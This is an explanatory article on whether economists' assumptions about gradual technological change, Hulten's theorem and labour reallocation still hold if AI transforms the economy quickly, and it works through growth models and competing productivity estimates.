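# Do economic assumptions about resilient markets and gradual change hold when technology shifts very suddenly?

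## The argument that sudden technological change leaves most people fine

In economics, technological change is any change that lets people make more, or make something new, from the same labour, machines and materials. It regularly destroys jobs, but many economists hold that nearly everyone ends up about as well off as before, or better, even when the technology arrives abruptly. They argue that a new technology affects a small part of the economy at a time, and that markets move workers and money to new uses. This reassuring argument is much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but people now mostly apply it to AI, and much of the disagreement is about speed.

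A made-up case illustrates the argument. Suppose a company releases a program that prepares tax returns as well as a paid preparer does, at almost no cost. In a country roughly the size of the United States, with 160 million workers and output of $30 trillion a year, 200,000 people prepare returns for a living and earn $60,000 each (the last two figures are invented). Their pay comes to $12 billion, or 0.04 percent of output. Within a tax season or two, most of them lose that work. Their former customers keep the fees and spend them on other things, such as restaurant meals or a new roof. Some preparers join accounting firms, some sell insurance, some retire early, and a few never earn as much again. If all 200,000 end up producing things worth their old pay, the country has the same tax returns as before plus $12 billion a year of other goods and services. National statistics barely change,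 even though the preparers have had some bad years.

The reassuring argument generalises from cases like this. It has five premises:

1. A shock to a small part of the economy changes total output little. (A shock is a change in technology, trade or policy that firms and workers had not planned for.)
2. Technology raises output gradually, because it arrives and spreads slowly.
3. Displaced workers find other work, and capital (buildings, machines, money) finds other uses. A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because employers no longer want that work from people, or not from as many.
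4. Spending and credit hold up in the meantime. The preparers go on paying their mortgages out of savings, a partner's wage or unemployment insurance, so the shops and banks around them survive too.
5. The gains exceed the losses and in time reach nearly everyone.

Defenders seldom state all five premises, which are less separate than they look in a list. The extra $12 billion exists only once the preparers have other work. Until then, the country has the same tax returns as before and 200,000 people out of work, and the longer that lasts, the more mortgages go unpaid.

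The argument also requires that the changing part of the economy stay small and that existing property and law keep protecting the rest. This condition usually goes unstated, probably because in most past cases it held without anyone having to think about it. The roofer's house, the dentist's pension and the preparer's unemployment insurance all depend on courts, tax offices and legislatures working much as they did the year before. The debate over "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest economic importance to doing most valuable work, is about whether AI could break this condition.

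### The basic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. A loaf of bread counts at its shop price, which already includes the flour. Because GDP uses prices, it poorly measures the value of anything that becomes nearly free. Once tax returns cost nothing, preparing them adds almost nothing to GDP, even though every household still gets one.

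Productivity is output per unit of input. Four bakers who bake 400 loaves a day have a labour productivity of 100 loaves each. If the owner buys a second oven and the same four bake 600, labour productivity rises to 150, but part of that gain comes from the extra oven. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures output against labour and capital together, so it rises only when the bakery gets more bread from the same bakers and ovens, for instance through a better schedule.

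The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input, task or good replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two quantities when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Butter and margarine have a high σ. If margarine gets 10 percent cheaper and shoppers buy 30 percent more of it per kilo of butter, σ is about 3, and margarine takes a larger share of their spending. Flour and yeast have a σ near zero. If yeast gets cheaper, a baker won't replace flour with it, so the bakery just spends less on yeast. Economists call two things complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Much of the dispute over AI depends on σ, because it determines whether something that becomes very cheap grows or shrinks as a share of the economy.

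The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, about 60 percent in the United States. The rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and patents. If the bakery replaces two of its bakers with a machine and sells the same bread at the same price, income moves from wages to the owner. If competitors do the same and prices fall, some of that income goes to customers instead.

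Reallocation is the movement of workers and capital from shrinking uses to growing ones. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) gives the example of leather makers, who stayed in business after the car arrived because car seats needed leather. Their case was easy because they could sell the same product to new customers, whereas a tax preparer has to learn to sell something else.

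### Four meanings of "small" and "sudden"

A change can be small in one sense and very large in another, and people on both sides slide between the senses.

One sense is the share of output. Tax preparation in the example is 0.04 percent of GDP, so even transforming it completely cannot add much. Hulten's theorem is the general version of this. An Oxford economist applies the same reasoning to much larger industries in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), arguing that manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20 percent of the American and British economies, so if AI doubled productivity in all of them, total output would rise by "only 20 percent".

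The 200,000 preparers are 0.125 percent of the workforce, about three times their share of output, because their pay is well below average output per worker. Occupations with modest pay can therefore look negligible in GDP and still employ many people.

The growth rate also matters, because it depends on how quickly a gain arrives. Spread over fifty years, the "only 20 percent" gain adds less than 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, and few people would notice. Over nine years, it adds about 2 points, which doubles the growth rate Americans are used to. Over two years, it adds more than 9 points.

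Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. The doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the annual growth rate in percent. The exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), with g as a decimal. The 10 to 15 percent in the table below is a prediction for American GDP growth by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, according to The Korea Times. The same article reports that Elon Musk expects more than 4 percent next year, and it treats both forecasts as illusions.

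| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 10 years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 | 122 |
| 4 percent | 18 | 148 |
| 10 percent | 7 | 259 |
| 15 percent | 5 | 405 |

Income growing at 2 percent a year multiplies nearly twentyfold in 150 years. At 15 percent, that takes 21 years, well within one working life. In some growth models, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

In this argument, a "sudden" change, or fast transition, should mean one that mostly happens in less time than workers, capital and institutions need to adjust. An office lease may run ten years, a mortgage thirty, and a professional degree four or more, and a legislature can take several years to rewrite a benefit system. An occupation can halve mostly through retirement over four decades, but not over two years. By this measure, the tax program is a fast transition only for the preparers.

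### The record behind the argument

The best-known evidence for this argument is that American income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year since 1870. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) calls that a pretty good description of the whole period, with temporary departures during the Depression and the wartime rebound. Electricity, the car, the computer and the internet all arrived in those years, and none of them raised the growth rate for long. This may mean that big inventions matter less for growth than people think, or that growth would have slowed without them. The economist Charles Jones presents the same record in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* but considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth. He expects tasks that resist automation to delay this.

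A longer series supports the same conclusion as the American one. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University found that since 1300 income per person in the world's leading economy has never grown faster than about 2.5 percent a year. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) bases its case on his result, arguing that if the frontier moves slowly, jobs also disappear slowly. Its example is the tractor, which dates from the start of the twentieth century and took generations to empty the farms of workers.

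John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution gave perhaps the fullest recent defence in a Cato Institute podcast, *AI must we act now*. He cites examples from the printing press through the steam engine to the tractor, and says that each time the monks, wagon drivers and farmers found other things to do. He recalled that 70 percent of Americans worked on farms in 1900, though the usual estimate is nearer 40 percent, which is still a large share. He argues that the fear of permanent joblessness rests on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed quantity of work. Most jobs are bundles of tasks, so someone who hands one task to a machine has more time for the others. Cheaper production also lets firms sell more. British textile output grew so much in the early 1800s that employment rose, even as skilled hand weavers' wages fell. New firms also appear that nobody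 had imagined.

Cochrane adds that the labour market already handles enormous turnover. He recalled, warning that he might have the figures wrong, that 2.5 million Americans lose a job every month and 2.6 million find one. Job losses among tax preparers would be small next to those numbers. But turnover also includes preparers who leave one tax firm for another, a move that would no longer be possible if the whole trade disappeared. Cochrane accepts that some people's wages will fall, and he expects "our children and grandchildren" to be the ones who are dramatically better off, so a preparer aged 45 would have to wait a long time for the gains.

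Tim Mahedy and Guy Berger of the research firm Access/Macro wrote in Mint in March 2026 that technology can reshape industries over decades but has never caused a permanent, economy-wide loss of employment, and that anyone who expects AI to do so has to show why. Bank of America makes the related point in Lichtenberg's *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic* (2026) that 60 percent of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. University of Chicago economist Alex Imas, quoted in The New York Times's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*, offers a reason to expect this pattern to continue. As food, then manufactured goods, then technical knowledge became plentiful, people shifted their effort to whatever was scarce next.

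The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has an interest in the argument because it invests heavily in AI, states the premise about shared gains most bluntly. Some people worry that a few will become fantastically rich, and the firm responds in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* that their spending creates new service industries. It claims that when this happened before, the result "left everyone better off".

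Economists are more divided than these quotations suggest. When the *Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists in June 2026 how AI would affect the number of jobs, eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

The historical record is good evidence that economies absorb large technological changes when these take decades, but much weaker evidence about fast changes, because nearly every case on the list was slow. The Economist acknowledges this limit, finding that no technology has yet *spread fast enough* to leave large numbers of people out of work for long. The historical support for reallocation therefore depends on technology spreading gradually. If AI does not, the tractor and the steam engine are no longer close precedents. The magazine also lists signs that would change its mind, including American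 growth per person above 2.5 percent alongside weak wages and a jump in profits, and heavy job losses in many industries at once. It expects any disruption to show up in a recession, when firms cut hardest. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, similarly warned in November 2026 that companies might lay people off in a downturn and never hire them back, as International Business Times UK reported in *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs*.

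### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 a group of economists publicly challenged the premise of gradual change. The organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Anton Korinek of Virginia (on leave at Anthropic) and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the press release for their statement, reports more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later the count was close to 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories range from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and include technologists such as Eric Schmidt and former officials such as Furman and Gina Raimondo.

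The text is three short paragraphs. The signatories write that "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". They name large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build incentives, guardrails and institutions that will "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". "Complements" here means helping a worker do a task (augmentation) rather than doing it in the worker's place (automation).

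The statement is emphatic about speed but gives few specifics. Its only number, ten years, applies to the power of AI systems, and it gives no date for effects on the economy. Korinek was more definite in the press release, saying that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades, while AI "may give us only a few years". In the same release, Agrawal warned against going through the change with institutions designed for a world without cheap, accurate prediction, which bears on the unstated condition about law and property. Shivam's *Economists, tech leaders urge governments to prepare for AI job disruption* reports that Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a laureate who signed the statement, told the *New York Times* that the danger is AI doing to office work what robots did to manufacturing, but in far less time.

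Acemoglu is the clearest example of a signatory who does not forecast explosive growth. According to Inc. Russia, in October 2026 he stood by his estimate from two years earlier that AI would be able to do simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20 percent of American work, that firms would automate a quarter of that work within ten years, and that GDP would end up about 1.5 percent higher. He thinks the models have improved faster than he expected but useful applications remain few. He wants the direction of the technology to change.

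Most critics don't dispute the claim about speed. In *This is something*, the free-market economist David Henderson accepts the letter's first two paragraphs but objects to the word "steer", which sounds to him like government control. Cochrane wants the signatories to identify a market failure before anyone regulates. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, doubts that steering is possible, since inventors cannot tell in advance whether a tool will replace workers or help them. He cites radiology, where the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists within years, but hiring and salaries boomed. Karpf, criticizing from the opposite side in *On the strategic function of anodyne statements*, treats such letters as publicity that keeps money flowing to AI companies.

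The exception is Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's longtime co-author, who explains his refusal in Geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*. He agrees that AI will transform the economy but does not believe it will do so by 2030. His disagreement is narrower than his title suggests, because in his rewritten version of the statement he allows that benefits and shocks "might come quickly" and asks for the capability to respond fast when they do.

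Smith and Cochrane both add that employment figures show no wave of losses so far, and Cochrane concludes that governments can react in real time if one comes. The figures are good evidence against the claim that the wave has already arrived, but they are less useful against the signatories, whose claim concerns the next ten years. Reacting in real time works only if a government can notice a problem, pass a law and set up a programme before most of the damage is done. Governments can do that when a change takes thirty years, but the record of legislatures suggests they may not manage it in three.

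### Assumptions that economists themselves question

Four months before the statement, Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, gave a lecture in Brisbane titled *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He discussed eight standard assumptions that AI strains, in production, wages, education, contracts, professional expertise, welfare, innovation and trade. He thinks the foundations of economics are strong and need extending. But the reassuring argument depends on several of these eight assumptions without stating them.

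Growth models usually treat technology as a single number, A, that multiplies what capital K and labour L produce, so output is Y = A·F(K, L). Leigh objects that AI acts on particular tasks. Where production needs every one of several tasks, the one hardest to automate limits total output, however cheap the others become. This partly supports the defenders' case, since it explains why a spectacular tool may add little to GDP, and such a bottleneck can even raise pay for the people who do the remaining tasks. But an average over many tasks gives poor warning of what happens when the last bottleneck is removed.

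Leigh contrasts the spread of AI with that of electricity, which did little for productivity until owners reorganised their factories. Chatbots went straight to individuals, and by his figures 800 million to a billion people use them every week. Leigh does not claim this shows that firms have reorganised, but he says few people expect offices to take as long to adapt to AI as factories took to adapt to electricity.

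Leigh's points about education and hiring cast doubt on the premise that displaced workers find other work. The standard advice to these workers is to acquire a scarcer skill and a credential in it. If AI makes routine thinking abundant, it is harder to predict which skills will still be scarce in five years. Leigh guesses that judgement and the willingness to bear responsibility will be. Credentials also become less informative, because a polished essay no longer shows that the student understood the subject. AI agents can flood employers with applications once applying takes no effort. The displaced tax preparer may be able to do a new job but have more trouble than before convincing employers of it.

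Leigh's doubt about welfare applies to the claim that people end up better off. Economists normally infer what is good for people from what they choose, assuming they knew what they wanted beforehand. But someone who discusses a purchase with a chatbot may form the preference during the conversation. In that case, higher spending is weaker evidence that the person's life has improved.

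## Why a large change in a small sector moves total output little

The first premise rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It applies to an efficient economy, meaning one where nobody could raise output just by moving workers or machines around. When one sector of such an economy becomes slightly more productive, total output rises by the sector's sales as a share of GDP, times the percentage gain in its productivity:

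percentage change in output ≈ λ × percentage change in the sector's productivity

Here λ is the sector's Domar weight, which is its sales divided by GDP. A sector that sells $1.5 trillion a year in a $30 trillion economy has a weight of 5 percent. If the sector becomes 1 percent more productive, total output rises by 0.05 percent, or $15 billion.

### Why sales are enough

The formula leaves out nearly everything one might expect to matter, such as how easily customers can do without the product or how many other industries use it. Suppose the sector makes 1 percent more with the same workers and machines, and the extra goods are worth $15 billion at current prices. Some workers may also move into or out of the sector. But in an efficient economy the last worker hired adds the same value everywhere, so moving a few of them adds almost nothing to the $15 billion, just as a small step near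 the top of a hill hardly changes your height. This is an example of the envelope theorem.

The weight uses a sector's total sales, not just its own contribution to GDP, because many products go into other products. If a flour mill and a bakery both become 1 percent more productive, the bakery gains from both its own improvement and cheaper flour. The weights of all sectors therefore add up to more than 100 percent.

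The theorem needs four conditions:

- The change is small. The formula gives the slope of output at today's position, and the slope may differ further away.
- Prices equal the cost of making one more unit. If a monopolist holds back production, a worker who moves into its factory adds more value than before, and moving people is no longer neutral.
- Everyone stays in work. Economists often express this as free reallocation, though for a small change it makes no difference whether workers can switch sectors, provided they all have jobs. For a large change it matters a lot.
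- One typical consumer can stand in for the whole population. The $15 billion counts the same whether it goes to one person or to everybody, so the theorem tells us nothing about distribution.

The made-up tax program breaks the first condition. Its productivity rose almost without limit, but output rose only 0.04 percent because each household wants just one tax return. The formula would have predicted an almost unlimited rise in output.

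### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Acemoglu's low forecast of growth from AI rests on Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the theorem to tasks instead of sectors. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. His first draft used four numbers:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

AI could in principle do or speed up 19.9 percent of tasks. Firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for only 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of these tasks, an average from early experiments with call-centre workers and people doing writing tasks. Labour accounts for 57 percent of the cost of the exposed tasks, and AI reduces only that part. Multiplying 4.6, 27 and 57 percent gives a rise in TFP of about 0.7 percent.

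Acemoglu's 0.71 percent is the total productivity gain for the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Tyler Cowen stressed this in a blog post that reused the draft's title, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He would have found 0.71 percentage points a year plausible. Acemoglu then lowered the total to under 0.55 percent, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, while many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no such measure. In June 2026 he still held to roughly 0.55 percent, according to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026). The corresponding rise in GDP is larger, 1 to 1.5 percent, because firms also invest more when productivity rises.

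Critics mostly dispute the inputs to the multiplication rather than the multiplication itself. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same method but estimates that 42 percent of jobs are exposed, counting a job if AI could automate at least half of its activities. This estimate is not directly comparable with the 19.9 percent figure, which is a share of tasks.

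The 27 percent saving looks reasonable for the tools of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts typical productivity gains at 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and 15 to 30 percent in most experiments at real workplaces. But the figure comes from early chatbots and may not hold for a whole decade. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tried to measure how the saving grows as models improve. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did paid tasks, some unaided and others with one of thirteen AI models. Those with AI earned 81 percent more per minute because they worked faster, and each year of model progress cut the time per task by another 8 percent. Merali projected this trend five years ahead, to the middle of the decade, when an assisted worker would be 175 percent more productive than an unaided one. With that projection,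 Acemoglu's formula gives 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or about 20 percent.

This is nearly thirty times Acemoglu's first figure, but much of the gap comes from two changes to the method. Merali drops the 23 percent factor, arguing that running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wage. Merali also enters a productivity gain where Acemoglu uses a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour spends 64 percent less time on each task. With a saving of 64 percent, the formula gives a gain of about 7 percent, or 1.7 percent if the 23 percent factor is restored.

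The experiment could overstate or understate the gains from AI. The tasks took about half an hour, and on those that required several steps with outside tools, Merali could not distinguish the gain from zero. But participants had only a chat window with few tools. The best models working alone earned grades above 6 out of 7, while work by people using AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had. Experiments on assisted workers may therefore understate what firms would save by letting AI do the whole task.

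Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reached a large estimate by a different method. The company's researchers had its model, Claude, estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without help. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated a time saving of about 80 percent. The company extrapolated this to an extra 1.8 percent a year in American labour productivity. After weighting by wages and labour's share of income, this becomes 1.1 percent a year in TFP, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth*. That is about 12 percent over a decade. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in the result, which relies on Claude's own estimates. The company later roughly halved its forecast to allow for tasks at which Claude fails, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI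 productivity forecasts in half*. When software sent requests to Claude directly, Claude succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks shorter than an hour and 45 percent of those longer than five hours.

*AI Economics* (2026) compares Anthropic's inputs with Acemoglu's and finds that they cover almost the same share of the wage bill, between 18 and 20 percent. Anthropic and Acemoglu differ on how much AI saves per task and on whether the saving is worthwhile. If a paralegal on $40 an hour saves five minutes on a twenty-minute draft but has to set up the tool and check for errors, the firm may gain nothing. Anthropic assumes that people who already use Claude for a task have decided it is worthwhile.

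The table shows how far each input moves the answer.

| Inputs | Ten-year gain in TFP |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's first draft | 0.7 percent |
| Saving per task of 15 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Saving per task of 60 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 42 percent of tasks exposed | 1.5 percent |
| Firms automate every exposed task | 3.1 percent |
| The last three together | 14 percent |

No single change makes a small estimate large, but several together do. Acemoglu seems to agree, since he told Fortune that really large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most kinds of thinking), which he doubts is near. His estimate is small because he expects AI to affect about 5 percent of tasks. If the share were 50 percent, Hulten's theorem would not imply a small effect.

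The formula also leaves out some possible gains. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu's choice of which gains to count. His estimate includes automation and help with existing tasks, but not faster research or tasks that nobody could do before. Acemoglu himself considers these new tasks the best thing AI could offer.

Data on output and pay have not settled the matter. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites Danish administrative records in which workers who adopted chatbots saw little change in earnings or hours, so saving time on a task doesn't necessarily raise a worker's pay. Imas argued in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026) that revised national figures had begun to show gains from AI. Such gains would be hard to reconcile with 0.07 percent a year, which is too small to see in national data.

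### When the change is large

Walmart and the American electricity industry each have a Domar weight of about 4 percent, so Hulten's theorem implies that equally large setbacks at either would reduce national output by the same amount. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, use this comparison to show that the theorem misses an important difference when shocks are large. Almost every business has to cut back if power stations fail, while people can shop elsewhere if Walmart does badly.

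They correct the theorem by letting the weight change. Electricity and the things it powers are complements (σ below 1), so when power becomes scarce, its price rises by a larger percentage than the quantity falls. Spending on power takes up more of GDP, and each further percent of lost power does more damage than the one before. When power becomes plentiful, the price falls faster than use grows, the weight shrinks, and each further improvement is worth less. In logarithms, the corrected formula is

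log Y ≈ λ log A + ½ × (change in λ per unit of log A) × (log A)²

where Y is output and A the sector's productivity, both starting at 1. With complements, λ falls as A rises, so the second term is negative. Because it contains a square, it stays negative whether productivity rises or falls. It therefore reduces gains and adds to losses. With substitutes, the sign flips. If σ is exactly 1, the weight never changes and Hulten's theorem is exact for changes of any size.

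Baqaee and Farhi draw on estimates that suggest whole industries are usually complements. They use an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.9 between the things households buy, 0.5 between labour and materials, and almost zero between different materials. Firms within an industry tend to be substitutes, so when one restaurant in a city closes, its customers can easily eat at another.

Their main historical case is oil. Crude rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to a peak of $37 in 1980, after OPEC restrictions, war and revolution reduced supply. World production fell about 13 percent below its trend. Crude made up 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972, and weighting the fall by that share gives a loss of 0.23 percent of world output. But by 1979 the share had risen to 7.6 percent. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7 percent, gives a loss of 0.61 percent, which is 2.6 times as large. The 13 percent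 is a rough figure, but the ratio does not depend on it. Even 0.61 percent is small next to the recessions of those years. The calculation probably understates the damage, because it leaves out any fall in investment or employment and any trouble with credit.

For good shocks, the same mechanism supports the reassuring argument. Total TFP in the United States rose 68 percent from 1948 to 2014, but would have risen 87 percent if every industry had kept its 1948 weight. Industries with rapid productivity growth became cheaper and shrank as a share of spending, while slower industries took up more of it, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. Part of the shift may have happened because people want different things as they get richer, and the calculation doesn't separate the two causes. Either way, continued progress in a few industries contributed less and less to total growth.

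Baqaee and Farhi also simulated an economy built from data on 88 American industries and applied productivity shocks of realistic size. A large fall in productivity in oil and gas did much more harm than an equal one in retail, although the two industries have similar sales. The simulation matched the actual swings in industries' sales shares when workers could not change industry. When workers could move freely, the swings were too small unless it was also costly for firms to change how much they bought from suppliers. The evidence is indirect, since changes in demand could also cause such swings, but it suggests that over a year or even four years, the economy behaves more as if workers were stuck in their industries than as if they moved freely.

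### A sector with 5 percent of spending

An example shows how much this matters for a very large change. Suppose labour is the only input, one sector accounts for 5 percent of spending, and σ between its product and everything else is 0.5. If workers can move freely, a formula from Baqaee and Farhi gives the exact answer:

Y = 1 / (0.95 + 0.05/√A)²

If the sector's productivity rises 100-fold, √A is 10 and output is 1/0.955², or 1.096. If it falls 100-fold, √A is 0.1 and output is 1/1.45², or 0.476. Hulten's theorem, applied in logarithms, gives an output of 100^0.05, or 1.26, for the rise and the inverse, 0.79, for the fall. The last column of the table covers the opposite extreme, in which nobody can change sector.

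| Sector's productivity | Hulten's theorem | Exact, workers move freely | Exact, workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 10 percent | +0.48 percent | +0.47 percent | +0.46 percent |
| Doubles | +3.5 percent | +3.0 percent | +2.6 percent |
| Rises 100-fold | +26 percent | +9.6 percent | +5.2 percent |
| Halves | −3.4 percent | −4.0 percent | −4.8 percent |
| Falls 100-fold | −21 percent | −52 percent | −83 percent |

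The theorem is almost exact for a 10 percent change in the sector's productivity, but for a 100-fold gain it predicts more than twice the true rise in output. The second-order correction also fails for a gain this large, overshooting so far that it predicts a small loss, so the table uses the exact formulas. However productive the sector becomes, output can never rise more than 10.8 percent, because the other 95 percent of spending goes to things that are as hard to make as before. In growth models, tasks that machines cannot yet do limit output in a similar way.

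So the first premise is more reliable for productivity gains than Hulten's theorem alone would suggest, provided that the sector's product complements the rest. If they were substitutes, with σ equal to 2, the same 100-fold gain would make output almost six times as large, and the sector would grow to 84 percent of all spending.

The estimates above also depend on σ. The claim that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking would add "only 20 percent" to output is exactly right in this model if σ is 2, but the gain is 13 percent if σ is 0.5. Merali's figure of 20 percent also holds only if σ is 2, and it falls to about 10 percent if σ is 0.5.

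A small sector can move total output a lot when its productivity falls. If productivity falls 100-fold, the sector's share of all workers rises from 5 percent to more than a third, because people still need the product. Those workers produce only 7 percent as much of it as before, and output in the rest of the economy shrinks by nearly a third because so many people have left. If workers cannot move, total output falls by 83 percent. New technology rarely destroys a needed input directly, but it could do so indirectly if firms handed an essential task such as payment processing to a few AI services, laid off the people who knew how to do it, and then lost the services.

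The good case also involves a large disruption to employment that the output figure doesn't show. The sector's share of workers falls from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent, even though it now makes ten times as much. In a workforce of 160 million, about 7 million people have to find work elsewhere. The 9.6 percent gain is calculated as if all of them had already done so, at no cost to anyone.

If the gain arrives before workers can move to other sectors, total output still rises by 5.2 percent. But the 8 million people in the sector make 100 times as much of something that customers hardly want more of, and its price collapses. Their combined pay falls from 5 percent of national income to about 0.05 percent, a cut of roughly 99 percent for each of them. Real workers would leave or retire long before their pay fell that far. Their actual losses depend on how fast they can move, which Hulten's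 theorem does not address.

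## What growth models say about a sudden acceleration

The second premise of the reassuring argument is that technology raises output gradually. Hulten's theorem can't test this because it only compares output before and after a change. Growth models also cover the years in between. Some support the premise and others contradict it, mostly because their assumptions differ about what machines can do and how soon.

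### How capital catches up after a jump

The usual starting point is the model that Robert Solow published in 1956. Output Y depends on capital K, labour L and technology A, which multiplies what each worker can do:

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Here α is capital's share of income, about 0.4 in the United States. Suppose the workforce grows by 1 percent a year (n), technology improves by 2 percent a year (g), and 5 percent of capital wears out each year (δ). Households save 24 percent of their income, which firms invest in machines and buildings. The economy settles into balanced growth, in which output and capital both grow by 3 percent a year, income shares stay constant, and the capital stock is worth three years of output.

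Now suppose A doubles overnight. The machines and buildings are the same as yesterday, so output rises by 52 percent (2^0.6 is 1.52) rather than 100 percent. Capital has become scarce relative to what workers could do with it, and its yearly return, after wear, jumps from 8.3 to 15.2 percent. Households save the same share of a larger income, so capital starts to grow faster, and output grows by about 4.7 percent a year at first. The ratio of capital to output moves back towards three at a rate of

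(1 − α)(n + g + δ) = 0.6 × 8 percent = 4.8 percent a year

At that rate, half the gap remains after about 14 years. By then output is 77 percent above its old path, and the return on capital has fallen to 11.1 percent. The full doubling takes several decades, and growth then returns to 3 percent.

Solow's model only partly supports the assumption that change is gradual. After a sudden invention, about half the gain comes only as firms add new machines and buildings, and growth speeds up only for a while. The other half arrives at once because the model assumes that firms use the invention immediately. Evidence for any delay in adoption therefore has to come from real firms.

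### When machines can do the work

Growth slows down again in Solow's model because of diminishing returns. With a fixed number of workers, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. But if machines can do everything workers do, adding a machine also adds labour, so returns no longer diminish. In the formula above, α becomes 1, the speed of adjustment becomes zero, and growth never slows back down.

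Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey revised in September 2025, start from the case of full automation. Output then grows in proportion to capital. The growth rate is the share of income saved times the yearly output of a unit of capital, minus the share of capital that wears out each year. The example economy saves 24 percent of its income and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year. If a machine produces a third of its own value each year, as in the example, growth is 24 ÷ 3 − 5 = 3 percent, no faster than before. If a machine produced its full value each year, growth would be 19 percent. Full automation therefore speeds up growth a lot only if machines can also build more machines quickly. If they keep getting better at building machines, the growth rate keeps rising.

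Land and minerals could bring diminishing returns back. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to these resources below 5 percent. If machines can do everything else and that share stays at 5 percent, output grows 20 times as fast as TFP in the long run, compared with 1.5 times when capital's share is one third. TFP growth of 1 percent a year would then mean output growth of 20 percent a year. If the economy cannot easily get by with fewer resources, their share rises instead, and they eventually hold growth back. Trammell and Korinek think this is far off, partly because human energy use is less than 1/5,000 of the energy in the sunlight reaching the ground.

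### Growth through ideas

Solow took technology as given. Paul Romer later explained it by treating ideas as something people produce. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu point out that any number of people can use an idea like the chain rule in calculus at the same time, whereas a building gets crowded. Doubling all the workers and machines in an economy should therefore more than double its output, because twice as many people are also looking for ideas that everyone can use.

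Charles Jones modified Romer's theory in 1995 to allow for ideas getting harder to find. In this "semi-endogenous" version, the growth rate of technology is proportional to

L^λ / A^β

where L is now the number of researchers. A higher β means that each advance makes the next one harder. λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. In the long run, technology grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that this ratio is about one third for the whole economy, so the number of researchers has to grow by 3 percent a year for technology to grow by 1 percent.

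Semi-endogenous theory offers an explanation for the steady record of 2 percent growth. Besiroglu points out that human populations can't grow by more than a few percent a year, and electricity and computers did not change that. Machines that do research would remove this limit on the research workforce, because people can use existing output to build more of them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that such models generally produce explosive growth once people can build labour.

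Partial automation need not accelerate growth. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this point with a model that Clancy explains using round numbers. Suppose an invention requires many tasks, and each task takes 1 percent more hours of work every year. Suppose machines also take over 1 percent of the tasks each year. The researchers who did those tasks retrain and move to the remaining ones, so each remaining task gets 1 percent more people. The extra people offset the extra work, and growth stays at 2 percent. Growth would accelerate only with much faster automation or machines that can do every task.

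The retraining matters because if machines did half the tasks instantly and the displaced researchers left research, the other half would still take as long as before, and inventions would arrive no sooner.

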